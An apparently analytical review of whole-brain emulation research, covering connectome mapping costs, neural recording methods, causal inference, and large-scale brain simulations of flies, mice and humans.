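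Getting the genes into the cells is a bigger problem. One of the better viruses for injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20% of the brain's cells. Neurons also must be alive to make the proteins, so nobody could barcode a donated brain after death. Unless living people accept gene delivery throughout the brain, a human map will probably have to rely on tracing neurons by shape, perhaps with labels that work on dead tissue.

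### The price of a mouse brain

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the cost and duration of mapping a complete mouse connectome. According to Schons, imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take up to 17 years. A similar breakdown from E11 Bio (2024) adds $800 million for aligning and segmenting the images. E11 Bio has an interest in making electron microscopy look expensive, but its imaging and proofreading figures match Wellcome's.

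Schons now thinks a full mouse map is possible in about five years for $100 million. He credits expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER.

PATHFINDER alone would not bring the cost down that far. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading bill by 84 leaves $83–250 million. At $10 an hour, 7.4 million hours of proofreading would cost $74 million, close to the bottom of that range. Either way, proofreading would use up most or all of Schons's budget, leaving little or nothing for microscopes and image processing. His figure therefore depends on expansion microscopy making imaging much cheaper, and on barcodes or better software removing most of the remaining human work. No team has yet shown these methods working together on a whole mouse brain.

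Later in the same essay, Schons estimates that a first mouse connectome would cost in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, and later ones tens of millions. The higher estimate is easier to defend, though it also assumes that proofreading becomes almost fully automatic. Even at that price, the first map would cost at most a twentieth of Wellcome's estimate.

Current projects are much smaller. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health launched BRAIN CONNECTS, a $150 million programme that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure to scan a whole one by 2033. One project, led by the Allen Institute, aims to image up to 10 cubic millimetres over five years with two 91-beam microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain in the same time would take 40 to 50 of these microscopes. A Harvard-led project, also aiming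 for 10 cubic millimetres, seems to have been hurt by changes in federal funding in early 2025, although the technical work continued.

In April 2026 Januszewski and Rieger wrote that Google had recently begun to map a small section of mouse brain, and that reconstructing whole mammalian brains "remains far out of reach". Januszewski helped to develop PATHFINDER, so his caution deserves some weight against Schons's five-year estimate. The two views are compatible if Schons is counting from when somebody funds the project and combines the methods.

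### Scaling up to a human brain

At 10 nanometres per voxel, a brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels. A 91-beam microscope running at 200 million voxels a second would need about 190,000 years to image it. A project would need about 19,000 of these microscopes to finish within ten years.

Doubling the voxel width to 20 nanometres, the upper end of what researchers usually consider adequate, cuts the number of voxels by a factor of eight and the imaging time to about 24,000 microscope-years. However, the coarser images would make the thinnest axons harder to trace.

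Storage is a smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the raw images of one brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). That is about an eighth to a sixth of all the digital storage available in the world in 2025, which they cite as an estimated 16 zettabytes. But compression software can already shrink electron microscope images 128-fold without harming the reconstruction. This would leave about 16 to 22 exabytes (thousandths of a zettabyte), still several times what most large commercial data centres hold. Labels would add to the total because each extra colour needs its own set of images.

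Cost per neuron gives a rough idea of the money involved. Allowing for inflation, the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent work on small animals costs around $100. For rodents, Schons puts proofreading alone at about $1,000. Multiplying by the number of neurons gives:

| Price per neuron | Mouse (70 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $70 billion | $86 trillion |
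| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 | $70 million | $86 billion |
| $0.01 | $700,000 | $860 million |

A human connectome would be unaffordable at $100 a neuron. At $1 it would still be extremely expensive, but a group of rich countries could pay for it over a couple of decades. Schons extrapolates that the first human map would cost about $100 billion, or slightly more than $1 a neuron.

Better proofreading alone cannot bring the price down to $1 a neuron. Wellcome's figures imply that it costs $2–3 million to run one electron microscope for a year. At that rate, 190,000 microscope-years would cost $380–570 billion, or $4 to $7 a neuron, before any tracing. Zanichelli and colleagues quote running costs of $1,000 to $5,000 an hour for each machine, which would make the total at least three times as high. A human map at $1 a neuron therefore requires much cheaper imaging, whether from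 expansion microscopy, X-rays or electron microscopes that cost far less to run.

Prices from mouse projects may also understate the cost of mapping a human brain. The human brain has about twice as much tissue per neuron as the mouse brain, and the gap is wider in the cortex, where the mouse sample held 120,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre and the human sample about 16,000. Imaging costs depend on volume, so each human cortical neuron will cost more to image. Forecasters who use falling prices to predict when the human brain will be mapped have to assume that improvements made on small brains will carry over.

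### What a wiring map leaves out

An electron microscope shows that two neurons meet at a synapse and how large the synapse is. It shows very little about which neurotransmitter crosses the gap, which receptors detect it, or which ion channels in the membrane determine how readily the neuron fires. Two neurons with the same shape and connections could respond differently to the same input.

Gap junctions, the direct channels between cells, are only about 2 nanometres wide and are also hard to detect across large volumes with electron microscopy. LICONN's developers made them visible by labelling one of the proteins that form them. They also labelled excitatory and inhibitory synapses, then trained a model to predict where some of these labels would appear from the unlabelled structure alone. If such predictions prove accurate in other tissue, researchers could map more molecules without staining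 for each one. But the mouse brain has several hundred kinds of peptide, many of them signalling molecules, and no current method maps more than a small fraction of the brain's chemistry.

A connectome also records one brain at one moment. Synapses can change within minutes. Axons can change over days or weeks, as can dendrites, the branches that receive signals. Wiring differs between mice because their experiences differ, so a map of one animal cannot show which connections all mice share and which it acquired by learning. Mapping several brains would help distinguish the two, but each brain would need its own full map. Researchers need measurements from living brains to find the rules by which wiring changes.

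## Measuring activity and finding the rules neurons follow

A wiring map leaves out much about how strongly synapses act and how readily neurons fire, so two circuits with the same map can behave differently. A neuromodulator such as dopamine can also change how a whole group of neurons responds without adding or removing connections.

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes 50 computer models of the fruit fly circuit that detects motion. All 50 had the same wiring and learned the same task, but training left them with different settings for their neurons and synapses. In some models, a type of neuron called T4c responded to upward motion, as it does in a real fly. In others it responded to downward motion, and in the rest it had no preference. The three groups did the task almost equally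 well, with average errors of 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357.

Recordings from real T4c neurons show which group is right. When the researchers kept only the models that matched this one measurement, those models also behaved correctly for two other cell types. A few recordings can therefore rule out many wrong models, but researchers have to make them in a living animal.

### Ways to record a living brain

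An electrode picks up the electrical signals of nearby neurons. It can time individual spikes to the millisecond, but it samples only the cells along its path and damages tissue on the way in. Researchers also find it hard to tell which neuron produced which signal.

Calcium imaging uses light instead. Researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons make a protein that glows when calcium enters an active cell, and they film the glow through a microscope. They can follow far more cells, but the glow rises and fades more slowly than a spike, so several spikes can blur into one flash. Voltage imaging uses proteins that respond directly to changes in a cell's voltage. It is fast enough to catch spikes, but it is newer and its recordings are short.

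Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) requires no surgery. It tracks changes in blood flow and oxygen, which lag behind the neurons' activity by several seconds. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) uses sensors outside the head to detect the tiny magnetic fields that active neurons produce. It tracks activity millisecond by millisecond but locates the source poorly.

The figures for numbers of neurons and speeds of imaging below come mainly from Zanichelli and colleagues.

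| Method | Neurons recorded at once | Speed | Length of recording | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | Hundreds to a few thousand | Single spikes | Hours, or months with an implant | Surgery and some tissue damage |
| Calcium imaging | Up to about 1 million (mouse cortex) | Usually 1–30 samples a second | Minutes to hours | Altered genes, and surgery in mice |
| Voltage imaging | Tens of thousands (young zebrafish) | Close to single spikes | Short | Altered genes, and surgery in mice |
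| fMRI | None individually, but covers the whole brain | Seconds | An hour or two, repeatable | No surgery |
| MEG | None individually | Milliseconds | An hour or two, repeatable | No surgery |

Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, even in the worm. The closest result is in young zebrafish, which are small and transparent. Recordings have covered about 80% of the brain in these fish, but were too slow to show individual spikes.

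Larger brains are harder to image because tissue scatters light. In the main 2025 study of mouse visual cortex, the deepest neurons recorded were about 0.4 millimetres below the surface. Recordings of single neurons in humans depend on patients who need brain surgery anyway. Edward Chang's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, can now track hundreds of neurons during an operation. Even a thousand would be only one in every 86 million neurons in the brain.

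### The gap between a mouse recording and a human brain

Schons compares recordings by multiplying the number of neurons by the number of samples taken from each one per second. His target for a whole brain is 200 samples per neuron per second, which is fast enough to follow most firing.

| Recording | Neurons | Samples a second | Measurements a second | Multiple of today's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
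| Today's best, in mouse cortex | 1 million | 20 | 20 million | 1 |
| Whole mouse brain | 70 million | 200 | 14 billion | 700 |
| Whole human brain | 86 billion | 200 | 17.2 trillion | 860,000 |

Recording a whole human brain would therefore require about 860,000 times as many measurements per second as the best mouse recordings. Sampling each neuron only 20 times a second would reduce that to 86,000 times as many, but would miss the timing of most spikes.

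In the 1980s, researchers could record about five cells 200 times a second, or 1,000 measurements a second. Schons describes the improvement since then as 1,000-fold, but his figures imply 20,000-fold over 40 years. If that pace continued, the remaining 860,000-fold improvement would take about another 55 years, which would meet Kaku's deadline.

That trend is unreliable because most past gains came from filming more cells near the surface of small brains, and the same microscopes cannot see into the middle of a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They also note that the longest recordings in any species are at least 100 to 1,000 times shorter than the animal's lifespan.

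### Why recording alone cannot settle cause

Suppose a researcher sees that neuron Y tends to fire when neuron X does. X might be driving Y, or a third neuron outside the microscope's view might be driving both. Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024), in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, show why a longer recording does not help. Call the effect of X on Y β, and the hidden input Z:

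Y = βX + Z

Fitting a straight line to the recordings of X and Y gives an estimate of β. With unlimited data, the estimate settles at:

β + cov(X, Z) / var(X)

Here cov(X, Z) measures how closely X and Z rise and fall together, and var(X) measures how much X varies. If Z also drives X, the second term is not zero, and collecting more data will not remove it.

The remedy is to interfere with X. In optogenetics, researchers give chosen neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein, then switch those neurons on or off with a laser. If the laser L flickers at random, it has no relation to Z. As long as it affects Y only through X, the hidden input drops out:

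cov(L, Y) / cov(L, X) = β

Pospisil and colleagues tried both methods on two simulated neurons that had no connection but shared a slowly drifting input. The straight-line fit showed a connection no matter how long the recording was, while the laser method's estimate correctly converged to zero.

Doing this for a whole brain would take a huge number of measurements. A fly has around 10 billion pairs of neurons, and a mouse around 10 million billion. A connectome helps because only about one in 10,000 pairs of fly neurons share a synapse. Pospisil and colleagues therefore started by assuming that unconnected neurons have no direct effect on each other, and that the effect of a connection is roughly proportional to its number of synapses. Their estimates could depart from either assumption if the data contradicted it. In a simulated fly brain of 121,327 neurons, starting from these assumptions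 cut the error at least tenfold for the same amount of data.

They have not yet tried the method on a living fly. In the simulation, the true effects were a distorted version of the synapse counts, so the wiring was bound to be a useful guide to them. In a real fly, the relationship between synapse counts and effects could be much weaker and could change with the animal's state.

### Learning the rules in small animals

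Maps of large brains will probably arrive long before full recordings of their activity, because researchers can keep dead tissue under a microscope for years but not a living brain. To get around this, Zanichelli and colleagues propose first recording the wiring, the molecules at each synapse, the activity of nearly every neuron, and the responses to stimulation in the same small animals. Researchers would use these data to learn rules that predict how a neuron behaves from its structure and chemistry. They could then apply those rules to a map of a mouse or human brain and check the results against scattered recordings.

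Lappalainen and colleagues' study is probably the best evidence that something like this can work. The researchers combined partial maps of the fly's visual system into a model with 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections. Neurons of the same type shared settings, so only 734 numbers remained unknown. The researchers set these without any recordings of neural activity, by training the model to estimate the direction and speed of motion in clips from an animated film.

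The researchers then compared the models' neurons with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Flies have separate pathways for light getting brighter and light getting dimmer, and experiments had established which change each of 32 modelled cell types responds to more strongly. The ten best models together were right about all 32, and the single best model was right about 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 neurons detect motion, which took biologists years of experiments to establish. For one cell type, Tm4, the models got the direction of the response to brief flashes wrong.

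Good predictions required both the wiring and the task. Models with the right wiring but random settings still predicted the preference for brighter or dimmer light, but they did poorly on the direction of motion. Models that specified which types of neuron connect, but not which individual neurons, did poorly overall, as did models that merged the cell types into excitatory, inhibitory and mixed groups.

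The paper's abstract slightly overstates the result when it says that the predictions used measurements of connectivity alone. The researchers also needed to know whether each connection excites or inhibits, which they took from data on the neurotransmitters and receptors that each cell type makes. Without this information, the predictions about brighter and dimmer light were unreliable. An unlabelled electron microscope map of a human brain would lack much of it.

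Knowing the circuit's purpose also helped. It detects motion, a well-defined task for which engineers already had training data. Nobody can specify the task of most regions of the human cortex so precisely. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) worked without a training task. He inferred from the wiring that six other types of fly neuron help to detect the orientation of edges, but he left the predictions for others to test.

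Tests on artificial networks give some reason to expect the approach to work in other brains. Lappalainen and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to predict each unit's activity from the wiring and the task. When the networks had 10% of the possible connections, the typical correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.85. It fell to 0.38 when they had 80%. Real brains have far fewer than 10% of the possible connections, which should make them easier to predict. When the predictions also used rough estimates of connection strength, the correlation exceeded 0.9 at every density.

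The main doubt is whether rules from flies will hold in mammals. Many neurons in the fly's visual system do not spike, and the model represented all of them with smoothly varying signals. Most neurons in the human cortex spike, and many are much larger than the fly's. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex with both a wiring map and activity recordings is an obvious place to check.

### The mouse visual cortex model

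Researchers can also train a model directly on recordings of neurons, without mapping the wiring. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice for *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. A foundation model is a large AI model that learns from broad data and then adapts to new cases with little extra training.

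The researchers replaced a 4-millimetre circle of each mouse's skull with a window. After at least five days of recovery, they held the mouse's head still above a treadmill and showed it videos while they filmed its neurons, typically 6.3 times a second. They trained the core of the model on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight of the mice. For each new mouse, they kept the core fixed and fitted only the smaller parts that describe the animal's viewpoint, state and individual neurons.

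The model's score was the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, adjusted for noise so that a perfect model would score 1. With less than 30 minutes of data from a new mouse, the model scored above 0.65 for the typical neuron on unfamiliar videos. Models that learned from one mouse alone needed more than an hour of data. The shared core also helped with images unlike anything in training. For drifting striped patterns, 16 minutes of ordinary video was enough for a score above 0.55.

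A score of 0.65 means the model accounts for roughly 42% of the predictable variation, which is impressive for single neurons in a living animal but leaves more than half unexplained. For the 11% of neurons with the strongest preference for lines at a particular angle, the model's estimate of the preferred angle was typically within 4 degrees of the measured angle.

The settings the model learned for each neuron also contained some information about anatomy. The researchers could use them to identify which of 11 cell types a neuron belonged to with 32% accuracy, compared with 9% by chance.

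By the definitions used earlier, the mouse model is a simulation of part of a brain. Its core is an ordinary artificial network whose units do not correspond to cells, whereas each unit in the fly model stands for a particular neuron. The mouse model covers excitatory neurons in a few visual areas of animals that were passively watching a screen. The recordings sampled activity once every 160 milliseconds, which is too slow to show the timing of individual spikes.

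Scientists already use such models in place of animals, because they can run millions of virtual experiments on a model. This has risks. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* notes that the model tends to place the part of the screen a neuron responds to closer to the centre than traditional measurements do. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* used models to screen over a million images per neuron, and lists the lack of direct experimental confirmation as its most important limitation. Andreas Tolias, the mouse model's senior author, is now working on larger models. Stanford's *The Enigma Project* describes models with about a billion adjustable numbers, trained on neural activity, visual input and behaviour together.

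### Plasticity and neuromodulation

Neither the fly model nor the mouse model changes with experience after training, but a real brain changes constantly, and some of its changes happen much faster than others.

| Timescale | What changes | What researchers need to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds to seconds | A synapse briefly strengthens or weakens after use | Spikes in two connected neurons |
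| Minutes to hours | A synapse changes more lastingly, often depending on which neuron fired first | The order of spikes, and the synapse's strength before and after |
| Hours to days | A neuron adjusts its sensitivity or all its synapses together | The same neuron over several days |
| Days to weeks | Connections grow and disappear | Repeated images of the same living branches |

Plasticity is probably the hardest brain process to measure, because slow changes in synapses depend on fast events. Many synapses strengthen if the first neuron fires just before the second and weaken if the order is reversed. The two firings can be as little as 10 or 20 milliseconds apart. A microscope that takes a sample every 50 milliseconds is often too slow to show which neuron fired first. Electrodes are fast enough, but they follow far fewer cells and do not show how the synapse changed.

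To find the rules for a whole circuit, researchers would need to record spikes at this precision from the same neurons for weeks. They would also need to know how each synapse changed over that time, but mapping all the synapses kills the animal. Researchers recorded from the mouse used for the cubic-millimetre map in 14 sessions, just under ten hours in total, before preparing its brain for the microscope. Those data can show how its neurons responded to videos, but very little about how its wiring developed.

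Small animals might help here too, since a rule for one type of synapse could apply to millions of synapses. But flies and humans may not store memories by the same rules. A model without long-term plasticity might still reproduce a few seconds or minutes of a brain's activity.

Neuromodulators make the problem harder because they can determine whether a synapse changes. Brains contain hundreds of these signals, and researchers have fluorescent sensors for only a few. Wang and colleagues used the mouse's running speed and pupil size as a rough guide to its state. Removing this information made the predictions only 2.8% worse, but these mice were just watching videos, and hunger, fear or reward could have much larger effects.

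### Stanford's Digital Brain Project

Most research on the human brain has to rely on scans from outside the head. The largest new effort began on 2 November 2026, when Stanford University announced a project to build a predictive model of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team aims to collect about 14,000 hours of data over five years from roughly 100 people, around 140 hours each. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens, his wife Mary and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are funding the project, but Stanford would not disclose the amount.

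The Stanford team will combine a powerful fMRI scanner with a wearable MEG helmet, so that each makes up for the other's weakness. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) lists ten rounds of experiments. In the first, volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. Chan's *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (2026) reported that, as of 11 November, the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit the volunteers.

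The project's boldest idea is that a model that matches both kinds of scan and people's behaviour could reveal brain activity in more detail than either scan does. The institute thinks the result might rival recordings from inside the skull. Combining the scans should rule out some possible patterns of activity, but a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains about 16,000 neurons, and many different patterns of firing would produce the same combined signal. The volunteers will also have the two scans at different times, so the model must match up activity that was never recorded simultaneously. The fly models had the same wiring and task but differed on T4c, which suggests how easily a model can fill in missing details wrongly.

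It would be strong evidence for the claim if the model could predict the firing of individual neurons in surgical patients whose recordings were not used to train it. The institute plans to test the model on other groups' data, on conditions absent from its training data, and against simpler models, but does not specify single-neuron recordings.

The team also wants to predict what would happen if doctors stimulated part of a brain, for example to move it from a diseased state to a healthy one. Showing people chosen scenes can establish how those scenes affect the brain but not, by itself, how one region affects another, because of the hidden inputs that Pospisil and colleagues describe. To learn how regions affect each other, the team would need data from people who receive brain stimulation.

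Models based on MRI can still be useful without such detail. *覆盖十六个国家十八岁至百岁参与者，近七千个“数字孪生脑”成功构建* (张, 2026), a news report from China's Science and Technology Daily, describes "digital twin brains" of 6,986 people in 16 countries. Each model divides the brain into 90 regions, averaging nearly a billion neurons each. Researchers adjusted each model until its simulated scan resembled a scan of the person at rest. The level and variability of activity in the fitted models, and the balance between excitation and inhibition, differed between healthy people and people with Alzheimer's or other dementias. The researchers have not yet tested whether a model can predict how a particular person's brain will change.

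Stanford's competitors include Meta and Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain implant company. In March 2026 Meta released a model of human brain responses, which Meta AI's *Introducing TRIBE v2* calls a foundation model, and Neuralink is also working on foundation models of brains. Neuroscientists disagree about what such models will teach them. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports on a published exchange between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault over whether a model that predicts brain activity can also explain it, and whether an explanation requires modelling the body. If Stanford's model passed every test the institute has planned, it would be a good simulation of large-scale brain activity, but researchers would still have to work out how it makes its predictions and whether the brain works the same way.

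## Running whole-brain models and testing them against animals

To run a brain model, a computer recalculates the state of every neuron hundreds or thousands of times for each second of brain activity. The modeller first has to choose an equation for a single neuron. Simpler equations let the computer run more neurons but capture less of what each one does.

### Two ways to model a neuron

Most large simulations use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a type of point neuron. Its main variable is the voltage V across the cell's membrane. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Twin Brain*, describe simulation software from Fudan University in Shanghai that uses a version of this equation:

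C dV/dt = −g(V − E) + I

Here E is the resting voltage, I is the incoming current from synapses and background activity, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and g is how easily charge leaks out. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, then V drops to a reset value and stays there briefly.

Suppose a neuron rests at −70 millivolts, fires at −50 and starts at −60. It has a capacitance of 200 picofarads, a leak of 10 nanosiemens and a steady input of 500 picoamperes. The voltage starts 10 millivolts above rest, so the leak carries away 10 × 10 = 100 picoamperes, which leaves 400. Dividing by the capacitance gives a rise of 2 millivolts per millisecond, so after a one-millisecond step the voltage is −58. The leak is now stronger, so the next step adds only 1.9 millivolts. The neuron fires on the sixth step. With a steady input below 200 picoamperes it would never fire, because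 the leak would cancel the input before the voltage reached −50.

A real neuron has branches, and a signal that arrives far out on one of them is weaker and later by the time it reaches the cell body. A multi-compartment model divides the cell into pieces, each with its own voltage and its own version of the equation. Each piece k also receives a current from every neighbouring piece j:

I(j→k) = g(j,k) × (V(j) − V(k))

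Modellers usually also add equations for the ion channels in each piece, so a spike can arise from the flow of ions instead of from a threshold and reset that the modeller imposes. These equations require more computation and add many more unknown settings for every cell.

### Why memory runs out before speed

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes between 0.3 million arithmetic operations a second, if it is modeled as a single point, and 4 million, if it is modeled with five compartments. A rough count gives 310,000, close to the lower figure. Updating the voltage 10,000 times a second, at ten operations per update, takes 100,000 operations. If 10,000 synapses each deliver seven spikes a second, at three operations per spike, they add another 210,000.

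The table applies these estimates, and the matching ones for memory, to 86 billion neurons. It is based on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that also train most AI models, with 288 gigabytes of memory each. Zanichelli and colleagues judge that one such chip is fast enough to run a model of a whole mouse brain, which takes about 0.1 quadrillion operations a second, but has too little memory to hold it.

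| Human brain in real time | Point neurons | Five compartments |
|---|---|---|
| Operations a second | 26 quadrillion | 344 quadrillion |
| GPUs needed for speed | about 260 | about 3,400 |
| Memory | 1.3 petabytes | 2.6 petabytes |
| GPUs needed for memory | about 4,500 | about 9,000 |

The memory figures are probably too low, because they are based on the 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron used for the mouse. If a human neuron has 10,000 synapses and each takes up four bytes, the synapses alone need 40 kilobytes per neuron, or 3.4 petabytes for the whole brain.

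Synapses take up so much memory because the computer has to store the target, strength and delay of every one, even though most are inactive in any given millisecond. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues found in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) that connections take up nearly all the GPU memory in very large networks. They expect this to be true for multi-compartment neurons too.

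Fetching the data is also slow. When a neuron fires, the computer must look up thousands of synapses scattered across its memory, and it does very little arithmetic with each. Processors must also send one another messages about which neurons fired. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *CerebroSim* that these messages averaged 357 bytes in a human-scale run, while network links work best with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Their simulation sustained 24 quadrillion operations a second on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen, only about 1% of the theoretical peak of the processors it used, so faster arithmetic would not have helped much.

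### Simulations with 86 billion neurons

The Fudan team used 14,012 GPUs to simulate 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) reports that one second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when neurons fired 7 times a second on average, 79 seconds at 15 times a second, and 119 seconds (about 1/120 of real speed) at 30.

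Nobody has a wiring map of a human brain, so the team estimated the wiring from MRI scans of Jianfeng Feng, who led the project. They divided his brain into cubes 3 millimetres wide and gave each cube neurons in proportion to its grey matter. They estimated the probability of a connection between any two cubes using a type of MRI that tracks water moving along fibre bundles. The software then used these probabilities to draw individual connections at random. An average cube of cortex contained about 834,000 neurons, and the scans could not show which neurons connect to which, or which way signals travel along a bundle.

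Lu and colleagues adjusted the model's synapse strengths until its simulated fMRI signal resembled Feng's at rest. After they allowed for a short delay, the average correlation was 0.93. But they fitted a network of only 200 million neurons, and much larger networks with the same settings produced nearly the same signal. A good match to fMRI is therefore weak evidence that 86 billion simulated neurons are behaving like real ones.

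The team also ran a harder test, in which one member rated how pleasant he found 30 pictures. They forced the model's main visual area to follow his recorded brain activity and let the signals spread from there. The model's activity had an average correlation of 0.53 with his scans across the brain, but only 0.35 in the brainstem. Ratings predicted from the model's activity had a correlation of 0.575 with his real ones, accounting for about a third of the variation. This is a real result, but the recordings used as input contributed a good deal to it.

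The September 2026 run on LineShine has about twice as many synapses. The table compares it with Fudan's and with two earlier simulations that Lu and colleagues list.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Basis of the wiring | Seconds to compute one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's Compass | 65 billion | 16 trillion | about 250 | Macaque brain | 388 |
| Japan's K computer | 6 billion | 24.5 trillion | about 4,100 | Distance between neurons | 322 |
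| Fudan University | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | about 560 | MRI | 65–119 |
| LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | about 1,200 | MRI | Not reported |

All four have far fewer synapses per neuron than the human brain's roughly ten thousand, though Feng and colleagues take the brain's total to be 100 trillion synapses.

They save the most memory by not storing synapses. Each time a neuron fires, a random number generator restarts from the same seed and reproduces the same list of connections. In a test on a small part of the model, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22% of what it had been. The method works because the connections are random draws that never change. A measured connectome has no seed that would regenerate it, and a brain that learns changes its synapses as it runs. An emulation would have to store its wiring, so the LineShine run is a weaker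 guide to the hardware an emulation needs than its size suggests.

Feng and colleagues left out plasticity because they thought there was too little evidence to set its rules across a whole brain. They compared simulations of a healthy brain and an epileptic one, showing 5,638 neurons from each, and found that neurons fired more steadily in the healthy one. They acknowledge a mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and real fMRI signals.

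A German-led simulation of the human cortex has yet to run at full size. Golosio and colleagues ran 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion connections on 1,024 GPUs of an Italian supercomputer. Futurism reported that researchers had demonstrated a network on the JUPITER supercomputer that matched the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, but in the paper those numbers are a projection. Golosio and colleagues also estimate that 35 trillion connections is about 10% of the cortex's total, so 100 trillion would be less than a third.

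### A more detailed mouse cortex

In November 2025, the Allen Institute and Japanese collaborators announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex that prioritizes detail over size. It has about 9 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. Each neuron has a branching shape divided into many compartments, and the model tracks ion flow and voltage in each compartment. The Blue Brain Project began in 2005 with similarly detailed models of a single column of rat cortex.

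The institute's databases of mouse cell types and connections supplied the neurons' properties and the wiring between regions. These data are a better foundation than an MRI scan. But the mapped part of the mouse cortex is only one cubic millimetre, so most connections between individual neurons must still come from statistical rules.

The simulation ran on Fugaku, a supercomputer that can perform more than 400 quadrillion operations a second. According to Feng and colleagues, it used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes, or about 62 neurons per node. Fudan's simulation had about 25 million neurons per node. Comparing the two gives only a rough idea of how much computing power the added detail requires, because the machines are very different and the Allen team may have spread the work across more nodes to gain speed. At 62 neurons per node, simulating the 16 billion neurons of the human cortex would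 take around 1,800 times as many nodes as the Fugaku simulation used.

Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, a co-author of Zanichelli and colleagues' report, called the simulation a "technical milestone". That is fair, because it showed that a supercomputer can run a cortex at this level of detail. It doesn't show whether the model behaves like a mouse's cortex. Researchers working on worms and flies have gone further in testing their models against the animals.

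### Why nobody has emulated the worm

Modellers already have the computing power and the connectome they need to simulate the worm. Its 302 neurons would need about nine megabytes at 30 kilobytes each, so any laptop could run them. Its wiring has been available since 1986, and biologists have since mapped about ten individual worms.

Modellers lack most of the settings they need to run a model of the worm's brain. A peer reviewer of *The digital sphinx*, a 2026 paper on combining brain and body models, described the worm connectome as unsigned, meaning that it does not show which connections excite and which inhibit. If modellers were unsure of the sign of only 100 connections, there would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible circuits. They also need to know how each neuron turns its inputs into an output, which is harder in the worm because its neurons mostly use graded signals instead of spikes.

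Recordings could narrow the choice, but the best ones cover only about half of the worm's neurons at once, and data on wiring and activity from the same animal are extremely rare. Some researchers have proposed using light to activate neurons throughout the worm and measuring how the others respond, which would address the problem directly. Progress on the worm has also been slow partly because few people have tried. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation for any species.

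BAAIWorm is one of the most complete attempts so far. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes it as a detailed model of the worm's sensorimotor circuit, connected in a loop to a simulated body and environment. The simulated worm senses an attractive target, its neurons drive its muscles, and its movement changes what it senses next. It reproduces the zigzag path that real worms take towards such a target. BAAIWorm falls short of a whole-brain emulation because this is only one behaviour from part of the nervous system.

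In the comments on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay about a 2026 fly simulation, one reader argued that the worm may be harder to model, neuron for neuron, than a larger animal. Each of the worm's few hundred neurons has a special job, so a mistake about any of them matters. Neurons in a much larger network are more interchangeable, so the wiring might do more to determine behaviour. Another reader replied that small random errors may cancel out in a large brain, but a missing signalling pathway affects the whole brain at once. A tiny dose of LSD, for example, changes activity throughout the human brain. Both arguments are plausible, and the fruit fly is a good animal in which to test them.

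### The 2024 fly brain model

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the adult fly brain with about 140,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, one for each real neuron, and roughly 50 million synaptic connections. They used each neuron's predicted neurotransmitter to decide whether its synapses excite or inhibit.

The researchers then switched on particular sensory neurons in the model and tracked where the activity went. Switching on sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. Switching on touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae activated the circuit that makes a fly groom them. The team also tested the model's predictions about feeding by using light to activate the neurons the model had identified in living flies.

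These results are impressive for a model with such simple neurons and no training on behaviour. They suggest that the wiring alone contains much of the information about some pathways from sensation to movement. Shiu now leads engineering at Eon Systems, a San Francisco company. When it announced its own fly, the company said the 2024 model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy (Human Progress, *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*). Feeding and grooming are a small part of what flies do, so that figure doesn't show how well the model predicts fly behaviour in general.

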